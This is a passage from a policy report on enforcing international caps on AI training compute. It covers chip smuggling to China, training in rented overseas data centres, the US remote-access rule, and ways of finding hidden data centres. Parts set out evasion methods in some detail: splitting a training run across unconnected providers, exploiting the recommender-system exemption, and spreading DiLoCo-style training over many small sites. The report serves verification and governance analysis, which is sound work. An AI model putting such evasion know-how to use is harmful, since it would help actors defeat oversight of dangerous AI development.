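If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the roughly 30,000 others went to China, the total is about 190,000. Epoch AI's discount for inaccurate reporting, typically 20%, reduces that to about 150,000. Epoch AI's low, middle and high values for the share of smuggling that investigators detect are 10%, 25% and 80%, which imply true totals of about 1.5 million, 600,000 and 190,000. These totals come close to the diversion model's interval, so nearly all of the interval's width comes from the guess about detection.

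Little evidence supports the 25% figure. Epoch AI based it partly on research finding that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher for chips than for drugs, because catching a regular smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable for large, repeated schemes like the one alleged at Supermicro, but it may not hold for smugglers who move a few servers at a time. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in six months, bundled into larger contracts.

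The resale model relies on a guess at the size of the market, but not on a detection rate for smugglers. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 distributors but had spoken to only some of them. The model also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips.

The two models roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not independent. They share some cases, and the resale model borrows heavily from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the same work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The lower end is the best supported, since Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total exceeds the 300,000 already alleged. The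 December indictment makes it less likely that the Megaspeed share is zero, though its allegations have not been tested in court.

Even the lower end is more than the roughly 230,000 H100s needed for a hundred-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed cap. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so the total does not mean that anyone in China could use them all for one run. That would hardly matter under the lowest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, because the 72-chip Blackwell system in Shanghai has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in a little over four months.

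## Training AI models in rented data centres abroad

Instead of smuggling American chips, Chinese companies can rent ones that are lawfully in another country, train a model there and bring it home. This is the closest modern parallel to the flying school at Lipetsk, although American law generally allowed the practice until November 2026.

*Chinese AI Companies Are Using an Absurd Loophole* (Wilkins) retells a *Wall Street Journal* report that engineers flew from China to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, each holding terabytes of training data. They connected the drives to servers in a rented data centre, trained their models, saved the results and flew back. Each trip took eight weeks or more to prepare, because the engineers could change little once the drives had left China. Companies were doing the same elsewhere in Southeast Asia and in the Middle East.

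Carrying data in suitcases is awkward, but it avoids a huge upload that a network operator could notice. The finished model is much smaller than the data. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single pocket-sized drive. That makes it easier to move than the Reichswehr's 50 fighters, which had to go to Russia by freighter.

### Who rents, and how much

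Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that half could power about 700,000 of them, slightly more than the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. The real number of rented AI chips is probably lower, because data centres also run websites and business software. Capacity that serves the Chinese market is also not necessarily used to train models.

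Nvidia tells its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. If every provider in Malaysia were a partner and obeyed the cap, the national share could not exceed 49%. A national average of about half therefore suggests that most providers are close to the limit, or that some are over it or not bound by it. Because the cap is a percentage, a provider that doubles in size can double its Chinese business. The cap also doesn't limit any one customer, so a partner with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to a single Chinese company.

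The largest known deal is about that size. In a 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites press reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani had previously owned about $100 million of hardware. If ByteDance took all the new capacity, it would be using roughly 96% of Aolani's equipment by value.

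The B200, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so ByteDance would have around 90,000 H100-equivalents. These chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. That is below the highest proposed cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would exceed the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about six hours.

The only models the committee names are Alibaba's latest Qwen models, which the company was reportedly training in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to Nvidia chips. The committee does not give the size or exact location of those training runs. It says that Chinese firms generally train their best models abroad and use Chinese chips for less demanding inference (running a finished model to answer users). The committee wants Congress to tighten the controls, and its evidence on both companies is second-hand. That evidence is good enough to show that large-scale renting happens, but not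 how large a training run anyone has completed abroad.

### Why renting was legal

American export controls apply to things that cross a border, such as chips, software or technical drawings. A customer who rents computing time sends a task and receives a result, while the chip stays where it is. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. At that time nobody was renting tens of thousands of chips to train one model.

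Officials knew about the problem well before they closed the loophole. Thea Kendler, who worked on export controls under President Biden, said of the trips to Malaysia that "this was something we were consistently concerned about". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much American computing power many countries could receive. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and took eighteen months to replace it.

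The House committee's report covers cloud rental under "What China Can Buy", not under what China "Must Steal", but the law may be less clear than that division suggests. The new rule's text includes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals by Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 still works by controlling chips, here those bound for data centres that sell Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the rule, also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts selling that much computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator has to get a licence. Owners and operators already selling that much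 have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide on licences case by case, so some may be allowed to continue.

Suppliers and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. This is a better check than the one Dutch officials made on IvS in the 1920s, when they objected to its German managers but overlooked its German owners.

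The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. Ten unconnected providers could apparently each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without any of them needing a licence.

The other large gap is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows each user. The bureau exempts them because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, and the chips that train them can also train a language model. ByteDance could truthfully say that it was using a data centre full of its chips to recommend videos. It would be difficult to check whether the chips were also doing anything else, because the civilian work would be real, as it was at the Soviet vaccine plants.

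The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would address this more directly by letting the bureau control cloud access in the same way as exports. The House had passed it when International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) appeared in mid-November 2026, but it is not yet law.

The Act would still matter now that the rule exists. The rule depends on somebody exporting or transferring a chip abroad, so it seems to miss Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States. A statute would also be harder to drop than the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and a later administration could abandon it as this one abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

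A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider would have to notice the misuse and choose to report a paying customer.

### What each party can see

Several companies may share responsibility for one rented cluster. In its guidance for the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognises that different parties can own the building, guard it, own the chips, manage the computer security and use the computing power. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts and local laws vary.

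| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Declared chip imports, building permits, electricity supply | The provider's customers, or what they compute |
| Owner of the building | Power and cooling used by each tenant | The tenant's customers |
| Cloud provider | The name on the contract, chips rented and for how long, power, volume of network traffic | The real customer behind a front company, or the model |
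| Chip maker | Its own sales, and whatever it makes its partners tell it about their customers | Chips that buyers resold, or what anyone computes |

A host state may not know who is using the data centres on its territory. Malaysia, for example, does not require data centres to disclose their end users. An official walking through a data centre can count the servers and confirm that they are running, but cannot see who has logged in to them.

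Even the cloud provider, which knows the most, rarely knows what its customers are training, because a customer that rents whole servers normally controls the software on them and can encrypt its data. Providers also have a commercial reason not to look, since a company training a valuable model would not rent from a provider that did.

Nvidia asks its partners for some information about their customers and depends on what they report. A partner that wants to stay under the 49% cap has to decide which customers are Chinese. It could easily misclassify a Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese parent, by mistake or on purpose.

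### Recognising one large training run

A provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and from these anyone can work out the most computing that customer could have done. Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days. If they run at half their top speed, they perform

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The records prove that the company rented the chips, but not that it carried out a large training run. The bill would be the same whether the company used all the computing time to train one model, trained fifty small ones, or spent the month answering its users' questions.

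Power use and network traffic would help to distinguish training from serving users. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night, and they exchange a lot of data with one another but send little out of the building. A chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours, and its answers go out over the internet. A customer could disguise these clues. Processing a large archive of documents also keeps chips busy around the clock, and a company can train at night on chips that serve its users by day.

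Dividing a training run among providers makes it even harder to recognise. Training software regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model, which the customer can load elsewhere to continue training. If the company in the example rents 2,000 H100s for a month from each of five providers in turn, the training run uses about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the cap of 10²⁵ that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Each provider would record only about a quarter of the cap. The five data centres need no connection, because an engineer can carry the saved copy between them on a drive. Training at all five at once would be harder, since the sites would have to keep exchanging results.

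To find the training run, someone would have to add up all five sets of records and know that the five customers were the same company. The American rule requires data centres to look for a customer's ultimate parent, which is the information needed to connect the customers. But each operator counts only its own sites and those linked to them.

Inspectors enforcing a limit on FLOP would not always have to identify the model being trained. If the cap is high, few customers rent enough computing power to reach it, and inspectors could ask those few to account for their use. But with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, any company that rented 230 H100s for a hundred days could have broken it, and many companies rent that much for ordinary reasons.

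### Investment, sovereignty and secrecy

Malaysia has strong reasons not to scrutinise its data centres closely. It approved 95.8 billion ringgit of investment in them in the first half of 2026. Asked about the smuggling allegations, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that "ours is a trading nation" and that Malaysia wanted to be sure companies followed the rules. The American rule is not Malaysian law, but it makes Malaysian companies accountable to the US government for which customers they serve. It also includes a warning that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

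Washington had some power over the industry before the rule came out. In the week the Megaspeed scandal broke, the Malaysian company YTL Power, whose data centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. One said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". Malaysian law had not changed. A host state that wants foreign investment may therefore come to prefer some disclosure to having banks treat every data centre as suspect.

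American companies want to build in the same countries. The rule exempts them from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries it singles out if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can get chips for a Malaysian site more easily than YTL can. The exemption does not cover the separate restriction on serving Chinese companies. The cost to the industry as a whole already looks large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis's count, companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business in the first weeks of the rule.

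Customers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A company's training data and methods are among its most valuable assets, and a Chinese firm has reason to fear that anything it tells a provider under American rules will reach the American government. But an evader would give the same reasons for refusing to answer, and a provider cannot easily tell the two apart.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training in China and using foreign data centres for inference, the reverse of the pattern the House committee described. They may have enough chips to do this, because since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Foreign providers' records would then show substantial business with Chinese customers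 but would not reveal the training.

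## Finding an undeclared data centre

When a company rents chips abroad, the provider at least knows how many it rented out and for how long. Outsiders have no such record of a data centre that a government builds for itself and doesn't declare, so they have to notice the building, its electricity use, its chips or its staff. How hard that is depends mainly on how many chips the government needs to break the limit.

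### Chips, days and megawatts

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Suppose an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is slightly more cautious than the half of top speed used in the earlier calculations. Then

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips, that is 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

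An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1.3 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per chip, while *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

| Cluster | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
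|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 21 kilowatts | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 H100s | 130 kilowatts | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The size of the facility inspectors have to find depends on the cap. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed, a violator with 100,000 H100s would have to run them for 290 days to exceed it, using as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed, 1,000 H100s drawing 1.3 megawatts could exceed it in a month.

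Newer chips make all of these sites smaller. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, like the one in Shanghai, does the work of about 180 H100s using roughly half the power.

### Satellite images of cooling equipment

A data centre's cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what satellite images would show for data centres of different sizes.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, but its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, the size of a supermarket. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits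 in a 12-metre container, with the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

There has been one public test of this reasoning. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published an open-source classifier that identifies data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

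Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would leave analysts with a thousand sites to rule out by other means. Satellites are therefore best used as a first filter. Their great advantage is that they do not need a state's consent, whereas a state can close its airspace to the drones and aircraft that would give a sharper view.

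All of this assumes that the operator has not disguised the site. Syria disguised its reactor at Al Kibar, and a data centre has a much less distinctive outline than a reactor. The classifier's detection limit of 10 megawatts also leaves room for a great deal of training. A site of 10,000 H100s, right at that limit, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, which is over every proposed cap except the highest.

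### Electricity records

Most buildings use more power by day than by night, so the steady load of a training cluster stands out in a utility's records.

Other customers also have steady loads, which makes an undeclared data centre harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many sites in China. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency miners also run day and night. The American government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average site's 75 megawatts would run about 58,000 H100s. Power records can give inspectors a list of places to check, and at this size the list is short enough to work through.

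The list of sites to check gets much longer when it includes smaller ones. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, not counting other buildings with similar demand, such as cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. The United States alone has millions of commercial electricity customers that draw about that much power.

Inspectors also need the utility to hand over its records, and in a state that is cheating, the government may own the utility. A site with its own generators doesn't appear in those records. Generating power on site used to be suspicious in itself, but American technology companies are now under pressure to supply their own power, so an off-grid data centre may soon look normal.

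### Counting chips

Chips are a better starting point than buildings, but knowing who bought a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but by mid-2026 it had used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centres that house only about 15%. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public information. A government could find more, because it could demand sales records and delivery addresses.

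Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a remainder of about a million chips, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a million H100s in one place would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days.

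Ownership records can also be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China. On paper, most of these chips had a lawful buyer elsewhere, and an inspector would have to visit that buyer's site to find out they were gone.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because inspectors can follow them from the factory. Once they do, the hidden stock can't grow, and the operator has no lawful way to replace its chips as they wear out.

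Future chips could also report their own position. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a scheme in which a trusted server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server, allowing for the trip there and back. The method would not find a chip whose owner had disconnected it, but a large number of chips going silent would be a warning. Most chips already in use can't do this, so the gap will remain until they go out of use.

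### Informants

Large clusters need a lot of maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Not every interruption means a broken part, but staff have to be on site day and night to reseat cables and replace failed equipment. They all know that the site exists, though not necessarily what it is for.

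Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private companies and weak against states. This seems right. An employee of a company that is breaking its own country's law can go to the police, but an employee of a secret state project would have to contact a foreign government while the state's security service was watching, and might not be able to leave the country. Defectors have done this, but a treaty can't rely on one coming forward in time.

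A small site also needs few staff, so informants are scarcest in just the cases where satellites and power records fail.

### Data centres on the seabed

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues published the first serious study of underwater data centres as a way to evade a treaty. These data centres are sealed capsules cooled by the sea and powered through a cable from the shore. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, on 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander's partly submerged data centre near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 65 times as much power as the Shanghai site.

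The study finds that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs are the main obstacle. In Microsoft's capsule, fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, and the company moved their work to the others. Failures would disrupt a large training run more, because thousands of chips have to stay connected and technicians normally fix bad connections by hand. A state could install many spares and accept long delays, but that makes sense only if hiding the site matters more than its cost or speed.

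The site would be hard to find once it was running. The sea would dilute its heat, and in most open coastal water the surface temperature would change by less than it varies naturally. Satellites can't see a capsule 35 metres down. Its transformers would hum, but an underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, which is mostly inside the coastal state's 22 kilometres of territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

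Building the site would be much easier to spot. Only 14 to 17 countries can make full-sized submarines, which take similar skills to build as the capsules, and their shipyards are visible from space. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay a heavy power cable. These ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can pick out ships that have switched theirs off. This works only if somebody is watching when the cable is laid, so a cable laid before the agreement would attract no attention.

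Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely choice than an underground site or an ordinary industrial building. They think a disguised industrial building would be the easiest of the three to set up, because its equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and its staff can come and go without anyone noticing.

### Training spread over many small sites

Satellite images and power records are suited to finding one large site. A developer could instead divide a training run among many small sites, which until recently was impractical because the sites had to exchange results constantly.

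Newer methods need far less communication. In the DiLoCo family of methods, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, compresses the changes by a factor of about 150, and sends them. The sites then average the changes and continue training from the result. For a model with 160 billion parameters at two bytes each, compression shrinks the changes from 320 gigabytes to about 2, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry in roughly three minutes.

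Rahman calculated what an evader could do with these methods while keeping every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published that draft. The results below assume ordinary internet connections and a run of about two years. The last column shows how much computing one normal data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

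| Size of run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

In the first row, two sites with 16 chips each would break a cap of 10²⁴ operations. However, Rahman's figure assumes that the chips calculate with shorter numbers, which makes an H100 twice as fast. On the assumptions used above, the two sites would need about two and a half years.

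The method wastes more computing as the number of sites grows. Each site trains its own copy of the model, the copies diverge, and averaging hundreds of them loses much of the training progress. A small site also has too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a small one for much longer than is efficient. Someone who spent $3.8 billion on 4,706 sites would get a model that an ordinary data centre could have produced with a fifth of the computing.

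These figures are estimates from a simulator. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the lowest proposed cap, and matched the quality of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. It lost less through compression than Rahman first assumed. But the simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, and the larger rows extrapolate far beyond those results. Rahman considers the general finding solid but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

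Network monitoring is unlikely to expose such a run. Each site would send less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home, and encryption hides the content. Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak against everyone.

Using more sites makes an evader easier to detect. If, for illustration, each site had a one in a thousand chance of discovery each year, independently of the others, the chance that inspectors would find at least one within two years would be 7% with 34 sites, 71% with 625 and over 99.9% with 4,706. Inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove what it was for, since 16 chips in a back room could belong to a university. Newer versions of DiLoCo also keep working when some sites drop out, so one raid would not stop the run. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time.

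Rahman also rates short-notice inspections and a chip registry with location checks. None of the measures scores better than "medium" against a state. Rahman still thinks that together they could bring large distributed runs back within reach of inspectors. The arithmetic supports that, but it gives little reason to think a cap of 10²⁴ could be enforced.

### The chance of finding a hidden project

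In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was hiding them. If a state tried to hide them, they wrote, inspectors couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Every estimate of the odds is a judgement, because there is no track record of found and missed AI projects to calculate them from.

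Combining detection methods should improve the chance of finding a site. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding it, informants 40% and power records 30%, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79%. But the methods are not fully independent, because a single disguise can defeat several at once. For example, putting a data centre under a power station hides both its cooling equipment and its electricity use.

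*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check on each other. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a branch of the scenario in which China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric station.

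Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing useful for AI progress is in large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI has traced only 78%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Epoch AI worked from the outside, while Plan A assumes that both governments open their records and chip makers hand over their customer lists. The higher figure is plausible if both sides cooperate, but it has never been tested.

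Plan A's verification supplement is mainly about the data centres that both sides have declared. Alexander writes that it describes monitoring equipment that could be ready in one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The equipment would not find a hidden site, but it would help indirectly by making it hard to move chips out of a declared one.

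The discussion below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the group's main estimate of cheating. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. With 80% confidence, the group thinks China could then keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. By the arithmetic above, that many chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days. So even the optimists expect that a determined state could hide enough chips to break every proposed cap.

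They are optimistic because they think a hidden project would be too slow to matter for years. The follow-up post estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, the final run-up to superintelligence takes about six times as long, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applies to a further tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 36 times as long. Work that took the open companies four months would then take the hidden project twelve years, with a range of four to twenty-one. Alexander reports the group's own estimate as more than a decade.

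Some people think a small project could move much faster. Kokotajlo replies that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months, so the present race is even more dangerous than the cheating. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold. The group is also less certain than readers might think from its numbers. According to the follow-up post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain.

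The argument about speed also works only for an agreement like Plan A, in which the open projects keep advancing and a cheating project starts behind them. Under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the countries that obey would stop advancing. A hidden project would then only need to keep going, and Kokotajlo accepts that even a small one could achieve a great deal over decades.

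## What the cases have in common and where AI compute differs

No compute agreement exists, so there are no known cases of a state hiding a data centre from one. The closest evidence comes from the older evasions and the two current ones involving AI chips. The table shows the years from the start of the work to the first suspicion abroad, and then to the evidence that settled the main question. For the Soviet programme, the count starts in 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

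| Case and start | Route | Host or cover | Years to suspicion | Years to proof | Source of discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air, tank and gas bases, 1921 | Offshoring | Soviet Union; private firms | 1 | 5 | A contractor's memorandum, then the press | German government fell; Allied inspectors left anyway |
| German submarine design, 1922 | Offshoring | Netherlands, Spain, Finland; an engineering firm | 6 | 13 | A speech in parliament after a press scandal; Germany later rearmed openly | Britain accepted German submarines in 1935 |
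| Soviet biological weapons, 1975 | Cover | Medicine and vaccine industry | 5 | 17 | An anthrax outbreak, then a defector | Private protests; site visits that lapsed |
| Libya's centrifuges, 1997 | Diversion | Malaysia, Dubai and others; oil and gas parts | 3 | 6 | Intelligence services | Seizure at sea; Libya disarmed |
| Iraq's enrichment plants, 1982 | Undeclared plants | Inspected nuclear centre; military zone | About 6 | 9 | A defector, then inspectors | UN inspectors dismantled the programme |
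| Natanz, Iran, about 2000 | Undeclared plant | Underground halls | 2 | 3 | An exile group | Negotiations, then UN sanctions |
| Fordow, Iran, 2006 or 2007 | Undeclared plant | Inside a mountain | 1 or less | 2 or 3 | Western intelligence | More UN sanctions |
| Al Kibar, Syria, about 2001 | Undeclared plant | False roof and walls | 6 | 10 | Photographs from inside | Israel bombed it; no UN action |
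| AI chips to China, by 2024 | Diversion | Malaysia, Singapore and others; server and cloud companies | Under 1 | 2 | Company records, trade data, journalists | Prosecutions and a trade blacklist |
| Training in rented data centres, by 2025 | Offshoring | Malaysia and others; cloud companies | Officials knew | Not a secret | Officials and the press | American rule of November 2026 |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. For example, the rumours of 1922 described a secret annex to the Rapallo treaty that did not exist, but they were right that the two armies were cooperating. Using the dates given here, the median across the eight treaty cases is four years to the first suspicion and seven and a half to proof. Chip smuggling came to light sooner, partly because American officials could demand records from American companies.

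### Who exposed the evasions

Insiders supplied the crucial lead in at least three of the eight treaty cases: an aircraft maker that had lost money, the director of a Soviet institute and an Iraqi defector. The CIA had also recruited sources in the Khan network, and someone took photographs inside Al Kibar. Inspectors were rarely the first to detect evasion, but they often supplied the proof, such as photographs of trucks in Iraq and swabs from a workshop in Iran.

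Baker distinguishes between finding evidence of an undeclared plant and then determining whether the suspicion is correct. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards agreements give it few ways to make that determination.

Chip smuggling fits this pattern least well. The public evidence of it came mostly from invoices, import totals, serial numbers and security cameras. Chips leave such records because companies trade them openly until somebody diverts them. A state project that had collected its chips years earlier would leave far fewer records.

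Insiders also come forward for unpredictable reasons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the discovery of much of Iraq's hidden weapons work to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law after a family dispute.

### What happened after detection

Governments often had evidence years before they acted. Eight days after the *Manchester Guardian* story, the Allies announced that their inspectors would leave Germany. Britain and the United States watched Khan's dealings with Libya for three and a half years before acting. In 2024 the American government proposed requiring cloud providers to verify who was training models on their servers, but then, according to Lawfare, "lost interest".

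Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The following year he asked, "After detection—what?", and distinguished measures that restore the military position that would have existed without the agreement from measures that punish the violator further. He thought restoration alone offers a violator a bet of "heads you lose, tails we're even", in which it gains if it goes undetected and loses nothing if it is caught.

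The numbers in a recent model of an AI pause show when Iklé is right. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. The values are illustrative. If a cheat caught in time faces a renewed race, cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5, so p = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 32%

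A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because the race is so bad for both sides. If one government instead values racing at 2.4, nearly as much as the agreement, the required chance rises to 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 88%, and going back to the race is close to Iklé's "even". If nobody responds to a violation, the cheat gets 3.2 whether or not it is caught, so no level of detection deters it.

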